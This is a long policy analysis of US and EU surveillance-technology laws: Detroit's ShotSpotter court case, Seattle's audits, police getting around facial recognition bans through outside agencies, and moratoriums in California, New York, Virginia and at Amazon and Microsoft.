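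Detroit's lawyers defended a similar move in court. The city's ordinance took effect in June 2021, when the police were already using ShotSpotter in parts of two precincts under a 2020 contract. In 2022 they wanted to extend that contract and buy sensors for new areas. The ordinance required them to post an impact report online at least 14 days before any council meeting or hearing on a purchase. The Michigan Court of Appeals' majority opinion in *Eagan v City of Detroit* (Swartzle, 2025) describes what happened instead.

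| Date in 2022 | What happened | Could the public read the report online? |
|---|---|---|
| June, July and 12 September | A council committee met on the contracts | No |
| 14 September | The police chief sent the council the report | No |
| 20 September | The full council discussed both contracts | No |
| 27 September | The council approved the extension | No |
| 28 September | The city posted the report | Yes |
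| 4 October | The council discussed the expansion | Yes, for 6 days |
| 11 October | The council approved the expansion | Yes, for 13 days |

Residents and a local nonprofit sued that November. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2023, counting the gap before the final vote as 14 days and ruling that this was enough. On appeal, the city argued that it didn't need a report because the ordinance lets departments skip approval for a new model of a "previously approved" technology, and this was the same ShotSpotter.

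The appeals court rejected the argument in October 2025. Judge Swartzle reasoned that everywhere else in the ordinance, approval of surveillance technology means approval under the ordinance. The ordinance did not exist until 2021, so no one could have approved a 2020 purchase under it. Both contracts therefore needed the full process, and the city had repeatedly broken the posting rule.

This reading matters beyond Detroit because most places with such laws already owned surveillance equipment when they passed them. If renewing an old contract counts as a new decision, the backlog of unreviewed equipment shrinks as contracts run out; otherwise, old equipment can escape review for as long as the agency keeps renewing. Other states' courts need not follow Michigan's, and other ordinances are worded differently, so drafters would do well to state in the ordinance whether a renewal counts as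 a new decision.

The residents lost on another point, their complaint that the impact report was thin. The trial judge had agreed that some answers were brief, but the appeals court upheld the report, noting that the residents had cited no standard in the ordinance for how much information is enough. San Francisco's empty annual reports raise the same difficulty. Judges can enforce a deadline more easily than a reporting requirement that doesn't specify what a report must contain.

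### The cost of breaking the rules

The Michigan judges found a violation but could not say what should follow from it. Judge Swartzle wrote that it was "not at all clear that there is any remedy". The ordinance makes it unlawful for a department to sign a contract that conflicts with it, but the court found no conflict in the parts of the contracts it had seen. The police had also held genuine meetings with residents that summer. Even so, the judge wrote that officials must not treat such safeguards as "mere technicalities" and that strict compliance "may well be needed". The court sent the question back to the trial judge, along with the city's arguments that the residents had sued too late and that there was nothing left to undo.

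The city's top lawyer, Conrad Mallett, said the ruling did not void the use of ShotSpotter, BridgeDetroit (2025) reported. John Philo, a lawyer with a legal group that backed the residents, saw a double standard, since courts can nullify a contract when a city breaks its purchasing rules. In a 1958 case that the residents cited, Michigan's supreme court refused to enforce a construction contract because the city had let one bidder change its bid without giving the others a chance to respond. The appeals judges were reluctant to apply the principle to surveillance without support in the ordinance. Detroit's council could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the ordinance that voids any contract approved without a timely report.

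The judges also disagreed about whether residents can sue. Detroit's ordinance, unlike San Francisco's, gives them no explicit right to sue. The majority let the case proceed because some plaintiffs lived in the precincts with sensors, so the surveillance affected them more than it affected other Detroiters. Kelly (2025), dissenting in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, would have ended the case on this question. Judge Kelly compared a ShotSpotter sensor to a person who overhears a gunshot and calls the police. In Kelly's view, the plaintiffs' real complaint was that the city had not informed them properly, a complaint any resident could make.

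These plaintiffs had a case because ShotSpotter's sensors cover particular neighbourhoods. Software that searches records on everyone in the city treats all residents alike, so under either opinion they might struggle to show that it harms them in a special way. An ordinance that covers such software therefore needs to give residents a right to sue.

The appeals ruling came three years after the council's votes, with less than nine months left on the $7 million expansion contract. On 30 June 2026, the day the contract expired, the council voted 5–4 to extend it for nine months at a cost of about $2.1 million while the city prepared to seek competing bids, according to Dailey (2026), in *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech*. All three members of the committee that had studied the proposal since May voted against it. The council president, until then a supporter,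 also voted no because the vendor would not renegotiate the price.

Council members on both sides had more evidence to draw on this time. According to the vendor's own figures, police responded to 24,225 alerts in 2024 and 2025, recovered shell casings in just over 12 per cent of them, and gave aid to a victim in less than 1 per cent. An assistant police chief described a gunshot victim whom officers found alive after an alert when nobody had called 911. One mother told the council that without ShotSpotter her seven-year-old son would be dead. But a member had asked in May for a list of wrongful arrests and lawsuits involving ShotSpotter, and the council's staff still had no answer ready the day before the vote.

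### Seattle's yearly reviews

Seattle's surveillance ordinance, which took effect in September 2017, includes compliance reviews. Each year the city auditor reviews the council-approved technologies of every department except the police, and the Office of Inspector General reviews those of the police. According to the Seattle Office of City Auditor's *2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, the auditor's staff compare data on each technology's use with the ordinance, read the impact reports, interview officials, and follow up on earlier recommendations. In San Francisco, by contrast, the audit published in October 2025 tested annual reports from 2022 and 2023, and the law had changed twice before the audit was published.

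The Seattle Office of City Auditor's *2024 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* covers the transport department's traffic cameras, and an appendix lists the traffic studies in which the department used AI with those cameras that year. New software can change what an approved camera does without anyone buying a new camera, so a city that checks only purchases would probably miss the change. Seattle also seems to act on the reviews. The office's *Status Report on the Implementation of City Auditor Recommendations* (2026) includes the 2024 review among its highlights of recommendations that the city carried out in 2025.

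Seattle also publishes its decisions about what the law covers. In the second quarter of 2025, its privacy office received 57 requests for review and judged two of the technologies to be surveillance, according to Seattle Information Technology's *2025 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025). One of the two was exempt and the other came under an existing impact report. A sceptic could see this as the New York problem again, with the city using old approvals to cover new tools, but most of what a city buys may also have nothing to do with surveillance. Unlike New York, Seattle lists its decisions every quarter, so residents can find the ones they disagree with.

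None of this prevented a dispute over Seattle's police cameras. By October 2025, privacy advocates were alarmed at the range of systems the city used, according to Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025). The Seattle Medium's *Wilson Pauses CCTV Expansion, Orders Audit As Councilmembers Urge Quick Review* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Mayor Katie Wilson announced a pause in expanding the police's camera programme until an outside audit of privacy and data governance was complete. Existing cameras would stay on. South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras?* (2026) called the same announcement a partial expansion. Wilson chose the Policing Project at New York University's law school as auditor, and critics objected to its funders and track record.

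The mayor evidently wanted something that the yearly reviews had not given her. The reviews check whether departments follow the rules the council approved, not whether those rules protect people's data well enough. A department can pass every year even as the rules become less adequate.

### Compliance and the amount of surveillance

In an undated draft written when more than 20 places had these laws, Southerland examines what the laws achieve even when cities follow them. The study focuses on Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, which are among the few places with a separate advisory body, and draws on public records, press reports and conversations with the people who run the process. Southerland finds two benefits: residents learn which tools the police have, at least when the police comply, and opponents get chances to limit or stop a tool. Southerland also finds that the advisory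 bodies lack power and capacity, that they may not represent the communities that police watch most, and that their reviews can become a formality that ends in approval. Apart from outright bans, Southerland sees "scant evidence" that the laws have been central in stopping police surveillance.

How damaging that is depends on what the laws are for. Southerland wants police to give up surveillance technology altogether and judges the ordinances as a step towards that. Many of the councillors who voted for them wanted only for police to use such tools openly and under rules, and by that standard a long run of approvals is not a failure. Williams found in 2021 that six places had put plate readers through their process and that all six appeared to have approved them. That could mean that nobody examined the proposals closely, or that the police had already dropped the terms most likely to draw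 objections. A better test is whether proposals change during review, as Oakland's drone policy did, but few cities publish their drafts and final policies in a form that makes the comparison easy.

Southerland also considers an objection from groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles, which would rather abolish surveillance tools than regulate them. They argue that once a technology is approved through a public process, the police can answer any complaint by pointing to the approval, so the ordinance may entrench what its supporters hoped to restrain. Southerland agrees that this is a real danger but still advises opponents of surveillance to use the laws, while pressing councils to amend them and to give more power to the communities that police watch most.

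## Do bans on facial recognition hold?

A ban avoids the danger that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition describes, because the police never get an approval they can cite. It is also simpler to apply than a surveillance ordinance, since nobody has to weigh a tool's benefits against civil liberties. San Francisco passed the first ban on government use of facial recognition in 2019. By May 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities and counties with bans on police use, plus Vermont, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Bans have failed when police obtained face matches from people the bans did not bind, and when councils loosened them as crime rose.

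### Borrowed searches in San Francisco and Austin

In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin, two of the largest cities with bans, had asked officers elsewhere to run facial recognition searches for them. San Francisco's police had requested at least five since 2019, and Austin's at least 13 since their city's ban in 2020.

Austin's police turned to Leander, a suburb half an hour away that has no ban. Leander's police had an account with Clearview AI, which built its database by collecting face images from the public internet. Austin officers emailed a Leander officer, David Wilson, who ran searches and emailed back most of the results. Biometric Update reported that some of the 13 requests led to arrests. Clearview forbids its customers to share their accounts, but it had not stopped them from passing on results. Its chief executive promised to try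 to close that gap.

The San Francisco Police Department (2023) had already described its searches in a February 2023 letter to the city's supervisors, which listed four requests by two officers. In May 2020 one officer sent photos from two robberies and an assault, in two batches, to a fusion center, an office where police agencies pool intelligence. In June 2021 the other sent images of a stabbing suspect to a fusion center and, six days later, to the police in neighbouring Daly City. No search produced a match, and a San Francisco officer eventually recognised the stabbing suspect. One request covered two incidents, which is probably how the Post arrived at five.

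The ban took effect in July 2019, but the department did not hold its first training on the law until 14 months later, after the first officer's requests. Ignorance of the law could explain those requests, which were made in 2020. It can hardly explain the second officer's requests in 2021, which came five months after a bulletin told the whole department that using results from outside agencies was unlawful. SFist reported that a police spokesman, Evan Sernoffsky, conceded that the searches broke the ban and said nobody had authorised them.

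### Why the counts are minimums

Whoever runs a search keeps the log. A records request to Austin's police would not reach the search history of Leander's Clearview account, so a journalist has to guess which neighbouring departments to ask. Officers who request searches by phone leave even less of a record. Besides official disclosures, the Post used documents from sources who asked for anonymity, according to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024).

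San Francisco's letter lists only the occasions when an officer explicitly asked for a facial recognition search. In 2020 the city's police sent other agencies a bulletin asking for help identifying someone suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, replied with a name it had found using face-matching software, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. The police said several officers had already recognised the suspect. The San Francisco Administrative Code requires departments to log results they receive without asking, but the letter does not mention this result.

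The centre's director told The Markup that it runs a face search whenever it gets an identification request. If so, an ordinary bulletin from a city with a ban can trigger a search that nobody in the city requested. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, alleges that the police send such bulletins as a hint. Sernoffsky called that an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and denied that the police routinely did this beyond the cases they had made public. The officers' intentions may not matter much, because the centre would run the search either way.

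Criminal cases seldom reveal other breaches of these bans. Police in Miami, which has no ban, used facial recognition to help arrest protesters but wrote only that they had identified them by "investigative means". In many places prosecutors need not tell defendants that an algorithm picked them out. The Post found at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States that involved the technology, six of them of Black people.

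### Few cases, many opportunities

Defenders of the bans can answer that the numbers are very small. San Francisco's police disclosed four requests in 43 months, when they must have investigated thousands of robberies and assaults. In New Orleans, where the council allowed limited use in 2022, police officially ran 13 searches in nine months, Biometric Update reported. Police in Austin, which has more than twice the population, took almost four years to reach the same number.

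This comparison is rough because Austin's 13 is a minimum and the New Orleans figure turned out to omit a great deal. Brian Hofer, who runs the advocacy group Secure Justice and helped draft San Francisco's ordinance, believes the city's police have broken the ban more often than they admit.

Still, the bans have probably cut use sharply. An officer whose department has its own account can search a face in minutes, while an officer in a city with a ban has to ask another agency for a favour and risk an internal investigation. The known breaches in both cities were searches done through other agencies, and there is no sign that either department ran its own system. A firmer estimate would need a count of searches from before each ban.

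### Whose results may the police use?

If a law only bans a police department from owning or operating facial recognition, the department can still use other agencies' results. The Markup examined 17 bans in early 2021, and officials in six of the cities said the police could still get results from elsewhere. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that another government body operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member there, voted for it under protest and told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." Boston, Madison in Wisconsin and Alameda in California had similar exemptions.

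The effect of a ban can depend heavily on how police interpret it, as two small Massachusetts cities showed. In Easthampton, a police spokesman said officers could use a match from another law enforcement agency but not one from a business. Northampton's police chief, Jody Kasper, said her officers could use both. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, answered that Northampton's law forbids the city to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and contains no exemptions. Marlow's argument is stronger, since reading and following up a match takes staff time. But officers follow their chief's interpretation until a court or the council corrects it.

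Berkeley City Council's *Ordinance No. 7,676-N.S* (2019), which passed unanimously, leaves less to interpretation. It makes it a violation for city staff to "obtain, retain, request, access, or use" the technology or any information that comes from it. "Request" would cover emailing an officer in Leander to ask for a search, and "use" would cover relying on the reply, regardless of who ran the search or whether money changed hands.

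The EFF presents this clause as a model and praises the rule that staff must promptly destroy results they receive by accident and log the incident. But the Berkeley Municipal Code also permits evidence about a specific crime if nobody "intentionally solicited" it from facial recognition, and states that nothing in the chapter limits the use of accidental results in a criminal investigation. Berkeley's police could therefore probably use a match like the one San Francisco's police received in 2020 after a bulletin that did not mention facial recognition. The EFF opposes such exemptions because they invite gamesmanship, but found them in only five of the 17 local bans it compared.

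San Francisco's ban has a different weakness, because it refers to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". A lawyer defending the police could argue that a search on Daly City's system is not covered. The argument would probably lose, because another clause excuses outside results only if the department did not ask for them. The police also read the ban as covering results from "non-city entities". A drafter could avoid the question by leaving out the reference to city-issued equipment.

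Austin's experience shows that good wording does not guarantee obedience. Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) covers both facial recognition and information obtained from it. The police may use the technology against an imminent threat if the city manager approves, and the city must promptly tell the council and the public why. Austin's officers nevertheless made more outside requests than San Francisco's. They have since done something similar with licence plate readers. Axios' *Austin mayor backs license plate readers after shootings* (2026) reports that, after the council ended the city's own programme, the radio station KUT found the police still using the technology through neighbouring agencies' data early in 2026.

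### Functions that come with the device

Most bans also have to deal with facial recognition built into other products. Many phones unlock by recognising their owner's face, so a strict ban would make ordinary city phones illegal. Berkeley exempts phones and tablets that staff use for city business, provided nobody has modified them beyond what the manufacturer supplies.

San Francisco's exemption is broader and covers any product or software with facial recognition built in. After completing the purchase paperwork, a department may keep such a product only if it cannot delete the function and does not use it. The department must also certify each year that it has complied, and post the certificate online.

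Some exemption is unavoidable and these conditions are sensible, but the exemption makes the ban easier to break. A department with dormant software may only need to switch it on, without having to find a willing neighbour. A breach would leave no purchase or contract for a council member to notice, and the main safeguard is a certificate that the department writes about itself. The 2024 voter measure exempts police drones from even these rules. A stronger version would require the vendor to disable the function and log any attempt to turn it on, and an outside auditor could inspect the log.

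### What happens after a breach

San Francisco's police department faced no consequences for its searches. Internal investigators looked into the first officer's requests and the city's police accountability agency the second's, but Sernoffsky would not say whether the department had disciplined either officer. Austin's ban is part of a resolution that declares it to be "the stated policy of the City" and attaches no penalty. The Austin Chronicle's *Council Recap* (2020) attributed that phrase to the council's limited power to compel changes in its police department.

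In July 2024, Secure Justice filed a lawsuit that sought consequences for violations in San Francisco. It alleged that use policies were missing and that the police had repeatedly violated the facial recognition ban, and it argued that these violations cast doubt on cases the district attorney had prosecuted. Hofer said the police had ignored every letter asking them to correct violations, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

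Other cities have written stronger remedies. Oakland allows damages and treats any violation as an injury to everyone, so a resident can sue without proving that the software scanned them. That would avoid the dispute among the Michigan judges over who could sue Detroit. Brookline, Massachusetts, provides for disciplining staff who break the rules.

The Bellingham Municipal Code's *Use of facial recognition technology in criminal or civil proceedings is unlawful* (2021) bars the city of Bellingham, Washington, from using information obtained in breach of its ban, or any evidence derived from it, in court or before any other authority. Minneapolis also excludes such evidence. This penalty is promising because it does not depend on a police chief's willingness to punish officers. But Bellingham's rule binds only the city and its officials, so a county or state prosecutor may be free to use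 the evidence. The rule also works only if somebody learns about the search. Police usually treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence to take to court, so defence lawyers may never know the rule applies unless the law also requires disclosure to them.

### New Orleans and the private camera network

New Orleans has had nearly all of these problems. Its police had used facial recognition since at least 2018, according to *New Orleans Police Continue Using Facial Recognition Despite City Restrictions* (Mills, 2025). In December 2020 the city council voted unanimously for a ban. EFF found that it also barred the use of results that someone else had generated with a city official's knowledge, which made it stricter than Berkeley's in that respect.

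The New Orleans ban lasted less than two years. Homicides in the two years to spring 2022 were 67 per cent higher than in the previous two, and the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked the council to repeal the ban, saying that police needed technology to solve these crimes. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* described similar resistance to bans elsewhere, and Vermont had already loosened its law to allow facial recognition in investigations of child sex crimes. In July 2022 the New Orleans council replaced its ban with rules that let police use facial recognition in some investigations, under conditions, but not as a "surveillance tool".

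The 13 officially recorded searches between October 2022 and July 2023 produced five possible identities, two of which the police judged to be bad matches, and no arrests. Around the same time, officers began using a much more powerful system that those figures did not cover.

The Washington Post (2025) revealed on 19 May that New Orleans police had used a private facial recognition network for two years without public knowledge. Project NOLA, a private organisation run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, has about 5,000 cameras, and the newer ones have facial recognition built in. Its operators keep a watch list, and the system can send an instant alert when a camera sees someone on it. Unlike an ordinary police search, which tries to identify someone in a photo from a crime, live alerts require the cameras to check everyone who walks past. The network had played a part in dozens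 of arrests, and the people arrested were not told.

Approval rules usually apply to a purchase or a contract, and Project NOLA gave the council neither to review. Stanley (2026) explains in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that Project NOLA has no contract with the police. Businesses and donors buy many of the cameras, individual officers deal with its staff by phone, text and email, and as a private body it is exempt from open-records law. San Francisco's rule on regularly receiving outsiders' data covers even oral agreements, but an arrangement between individual officers and a friendly former colleague could still go unnoticed.

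Shortly before the Post's report appeared, the police said they would suspend their use of the system. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police chief, promised to stop anything that fell outside the ordinance. The system's supporters credit it with a pronounced drop in crime, according to The Marshall Project (2025). The council considered a law endorsing Project NOLA but did not pass it, so the 2022 rules stayed in place.

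Officers kept using the network anyway. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained emails showing that they were still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025, about seven months after the supposed pause. In one, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account and that Kirkpatrick had visited his office the day before. Wollenweber also found that the department had never ordered officers to stop. When he filed a complaint, the department dismissed it, saying that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition.

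If that interpretation stands, police can avoid almost any limit on their use of facial recognition, whether a ban or a permission with conditions, by having someone else run the search. Berkeley's wording would have made the interpretation much harder to defend, since a detective who emails a photo for matching is plainly requesting information from the technology.

It is unclear whether the practice has continued into late 2026. When Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU, wrote in April, Wollenweber had received no records from after November 2025. Stanley saw no sign that officers had stopped using the system and inferred that they were still using it, which is reasonable because the department denied there was anything to stop. The council has since turned to police drones, and in August it unanimously required quarterly public reports on them, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police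 Drone Program Expands* (2026).

### Federal agents on city streets

Even a well-drafted and well-enforced ban binds only the government that passed it and, for bans such as Portland, Oregon's, the businesses it covers. Portland's ban allows facial recognition where federal law requires it, as for border officers at the airport, and Austin's resolution also accepts federal rules at its airport.

Federal use has since moved well beyond airports. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) reported that by July 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had adapted border technology to identify migrants, activists and protesters on the street. An officer points a phone at someone, and ICE's app, Mobile Fortify, searches government databases for the face. It returns biographical details and shows whether the person is under an order of removal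 from the country. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the app has made mistakes, including misidentifying one woman twice, and that officers have used it on American citizens.

City bans on facial recognition do not apply to ICE agents. San Francisco's ban covers city departments, and Berkeley's covers the city manager and those who act on the manager's behalf. An ICE agent can therefore scan a face on a street in either city without breaking the local law. Residents who pressed for a ban to avoid being identified in public get much less protection than they may think, and their city council cannot extend the ban to ICE by rewriting it.

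A council has more say over whether its own police join in. Cox obtained an internal document in which the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, planned to give a second app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. The app would check a face against hundreds of millions of images to establish immigration status. Nate Wessler of the ACLU said that the system would keep the data for 15 years and that local police have no training in immigration decisions. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some officers already had one.

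The effect of this offer in cities with bans will depend on clauses that councils wrote years earlier with fusion centers and the FBI in mind. Berkeley's ordinance forbids police to access facial recognition from any source, so they could not lawfully open the app. Pittsburgh exempts technology that another government body operates, which seems to let its police use the app freely.

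## What happens when a pause is meant to last until rules exist?

Some state legislatures and two of the largest companies selling facial recognition chose a pause instead of a ban, hoping somebody would write rules before use resumed. The outcome depended mostly on what would end the pause and whether use was legal while nobody acted.

### California: waiting for a date

In 2019 California's legislature barred police from adding facial recognition or other biometric surveillance to officers' body cameras until 1 January 2023. ACLU California Action backed a bill by Senator Bradford to make the ban permanent, but the bill did not become law and the ban expired on schedule.

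A few months later, Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced a bill to restore the pause for ten years, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023). The committee cut this to three years, reasoning that technology improves quickly and legislators should look at it again. More than 50 civil rights and social justice groups supported the bill, and more than 20 law enforcement organisations opposed it. It cleared the Public Safety Committee by 6 votes to 2 but never passed, and the ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* lists it as inactive. Even if it had passed, the new pause would have run out on 1 January 2027.

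The law let the first pause end without making police wait for evidence that the technology was ready. The committee cited a 2020 dissertation from Purdue University that found error rates as high as 100 per cent when the officer wearing the camera was moving. Its author expected that better cameras and software might close the gap, and in the six years since, they may well have done so.

Wilson also argued that face scanning by every officer on patrol would be like making Californians show photo ID to each officer they pass. Better software would make this problem worse. A temporary pause makes sense if the worry is accuracy, which can improve with time. Someone who objects to the surveillance itself wants a ban, and the supporters of the California bills seem to have accepted a pause because it was what they could get.

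The 2023 bill would have counted a request to another agency as "use", at least for images from officers' cameras. That would have covered emailed searches like those San Francisco's police arranged with neighbouring agencies. After the bill stalled, one remaining obstacle to facial recognition on body cameras was the policy of Axon, their most prominent maker. Axon had rejected the technology because of the risk of inaccuracy and abuse, but it could change that policy without a vote.

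### New York: waiting for a study

A New York State law of December 2020 barred public and private schools from buying or using biometric identification technology, except for some checks on employees and job applicants. The pause would last until 1 July 2022 or until the state's education commissioner authorised the technology, whichever came later. The commissioner could not authorise it until the state's technology office had published a report covering twelve topics, including students' privacy and civil rights.

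The report came out on 7 August 2023, 13 months after the earliest date the pause could have ended. Under California's design, schools could have installed the cameras during those months. New York's prohibition stayed in force until the work was finished because of the words "whichever occurs later."

Commissioner Betty Rosa decided seven weeks later. Her order (New York State Education Department, 2023) forbids schools to buy or use facial recognition until a commissioner issues a new order. The ban also covers applying for grants, which is how the projects Crump studied escaped notice. Schools that had already bought the technology with money from a state bond programme had to stop using it and certify that they had. For other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers, each school may decide for itself after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. The order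 does not require anyone outside the school to check that it considered these.

Newsday's *New York bans facial recognition in schools* (2023) described this outcome as a ban, while the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) described it as the end of one. Both descriptions are fair, because the pause had covered nearly all biometrics and Rosa kept it only for facial recognition. The remaining restriction is strictly still a moratorium, since a single official can lift it at any time.

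Rosa refused facial recognition mainly because studies had found that the software might produce more false matches for several groups, including children and people of colour, and because schools could use it without parents' consent. There was also little information about real situations in which it had detected and helped prevent violence.

The second reason will be hard for a school to overcome. As with Berkeley's cameras, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, in this case schools in other states. Attacks on schools are also rare enough that even a large trial might not show whether the cameras prevent them. The commissioner was probably right to put the burden of proof on those who want to scan children's faces, but the order does not describe what proof would be enough.

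### Virginia: waiting for a statute

In 2021, Virginia's legislature passed a law forbidding local and campus police to buy or deploy facial recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it, so the pause would last until the legislature decided otherwise. According to the Virginia Public Access Project's summary, departments already using the technology had to stop after 1 July 2021 unless they had such authorisation. Virginia had no exemption for existing equipment like the one that left much of San Francisco's in use. The law did not cover the state police.

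A statute that did not mention facial recognition would not count as permission. The legislature also specified that any future statute must keep the technology under the department's exclusive control and require a warrant for access to its data.

In March 2022, eight months after the ban took effect, Virginia legislators approved a law to replace it, as Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported. Lawmakers had seen the ban as only a temporary measure, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. Most members of both parties in both chambers voted for the new law, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The trade group, whose members sell security equipment, called it the most stringent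 law in the country regulating police use of facial recognition.

That description has some merit. The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) is itself a fairly detailed readiness condition. No department could use the technology until the state police had published a model policy and the department had published its own. A state purchasing office had to approve the software. The law listed 14 permitted uses, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a dead body, and banned tracking an identified person in public in real time. Police could not rely on a match in a warrant application. An operator who broke the rules committed a misdemeanour, and the department had to dismiss anyone who broke them twice.

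The accuracy test was weaker than it looks. The software had to score at least 98 per cent for "true positives" on one or more relevant sets of images in a federal test. That score measures how often software finds the right person when that person is there to be found. It doesn't limit how often the software proposes the wrong person, which is the error behind wrongful arrests. A second requirement, that performance vary little between demographic groups, helps with fairness but would allow software with a high rate of false matches, as long as the rate was similar across groups.

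The 2022 law also deleted the terms that the 2021 law had set for it, including exclusive control and a warrant requirement. A pause "until a statute allows it" bars police from starting merely because nobody has legislated, but it cannot guarantee a good statute, because one legislature cannot bind the next.

Hardly any police departments then used the technology. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that none had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. The state police had owned a system but reported no searches, and gave it up in March 2024. The lack of reported use prompted the department to survey 199 local and campus forces. It analysed answers from 154, of which 151 had not used facial recognition, either directly or through another agency.

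The other three had, and two of them told the department that they had not reported it because the investigations were still open. The third had not known that it had to report. The law lets police leave out details that could compromise a case, but this does not clearly excuse filing no report at all. The survey relied on what forces chose to disclose, so three is best read as a minimum.

Police who had never considered the technology mostly cited a lack of money (67 answers) or no particular reason (57). Only eight answers mentioned the difficulty of complying with the state's policy or reporting rules, so Virginia's strict conditions do not seem to be why police stayed away. It is also hard to argue that the 2021 ban had been holding back many investigations, at least outside the few larger departments that could afford the software.

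The legislature had asked for this report to help it review the law before it expired on 1 July 2026. Because there was almost no use to study, the department made no recommendations. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), written to train prosecutors and police, lists the law as expiring on that date. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, as published for July 2026, shows the 2021 wording back in force for campus police. The expiring act had amended the section on local police in the same way, so local police should be back under the ban too.

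The same expiry had the opposite effect on the state police, who appear to have gone from detailed rules on facial recognition to no specific ones. The 2021 ban never applied to them, and the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, which contained their limits, was effective only until 1 July. The revived ban on local police also covers only buying and deploying the technology, and doesn't mention asking someone else to search. If the state police acquired a new system, a local officer could send them a photo and argue, as New Orleans police have, that sending a photo to another organisation is not a "use".

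### Amazon and Microsoft: waiting for Congress

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, three technology companies announced limits on facial recognition within a few days. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose versions. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, Rekognition, which it hoped would give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft set no end date. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", according to Consumer Reports' *Big Tech Backs Away From Supplying Facial Recognition to Police*.

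Amazon's pause resembled California's, and Microsoft's resembled Virginia's, except that neither company could make Congress act. In May 2021, with its one-year pause nearly over and no federal law in sight, Amazon removed the time limit. Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* reported that a spokesperson would say only that the restriction was now indefinite. Amazon's pause was then roughly the same as Microsoft's original one. There is still no national law. In April 2023, the California committee that considered Wilson's bill was still citing both companies' refusal to sell to police.

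The pledges were narrower than the headlines suggested. Amazon did not say it would stop working with federal clients such as the FBI or immigration officials. It also kept Rekognition available to groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children, as Smart Cities Dive noted. Microsoft's condition, as Smith stated it, concerned police departments. Police could still buy facial recognition from other companies. Clearview AI, whose software later ran the searches for Austin's police, declined to comment on its plans in 2020, as did the Japanese supplier NEC. Virginia's state police got their system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company.

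Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future called the pledges a public relations stunt and argued that the companies were asking for regulation because they wanted their own lawyers to help write it. The suspicion had some basis, since a state senator who worked for Microsoft had written Washington state's recently passed facial recognition law, and advocates thought its protections too weak. A seller who promises to wait for a law gains from any law that lets sales resume, however weak. Smith's phrase about human rights was meant to exclude weak laws, but Microsoft would decide whether a law qualified. The UN's 2021 call for moratoriums until "adequate safeguards" exist also leaves open who decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

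Still, the pledges cost the companies some sales, and they lasted longer than California's statute did. But they were voluntary, and Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who welcomed them at the time, warned that "self-regulation by public shaming is not a long-term strategy".

### The European Union: waiting for a law, then for permission

The strictest condition of this kind is in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence. It forbids police to use live facial recognition, and other systems that identify people remotely by their bodies, in places open to the public. A member state can lift the prohibition for three purposes, but only by passing its own law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists them:

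- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in a serious crime that appears on the Act's list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

After a national law passes, the police must still assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and register it in an EU database before switching the cameras on. They also need advance permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority. The search must normally be for one particular person, and limited in time and place. Two trained people must separately confirm any match before anyone acts on it. The police must also notify two regulators of each use.

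In an emergency, police may start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. San Francisco, by comparison, gives departments 60 days to report an emergency use.

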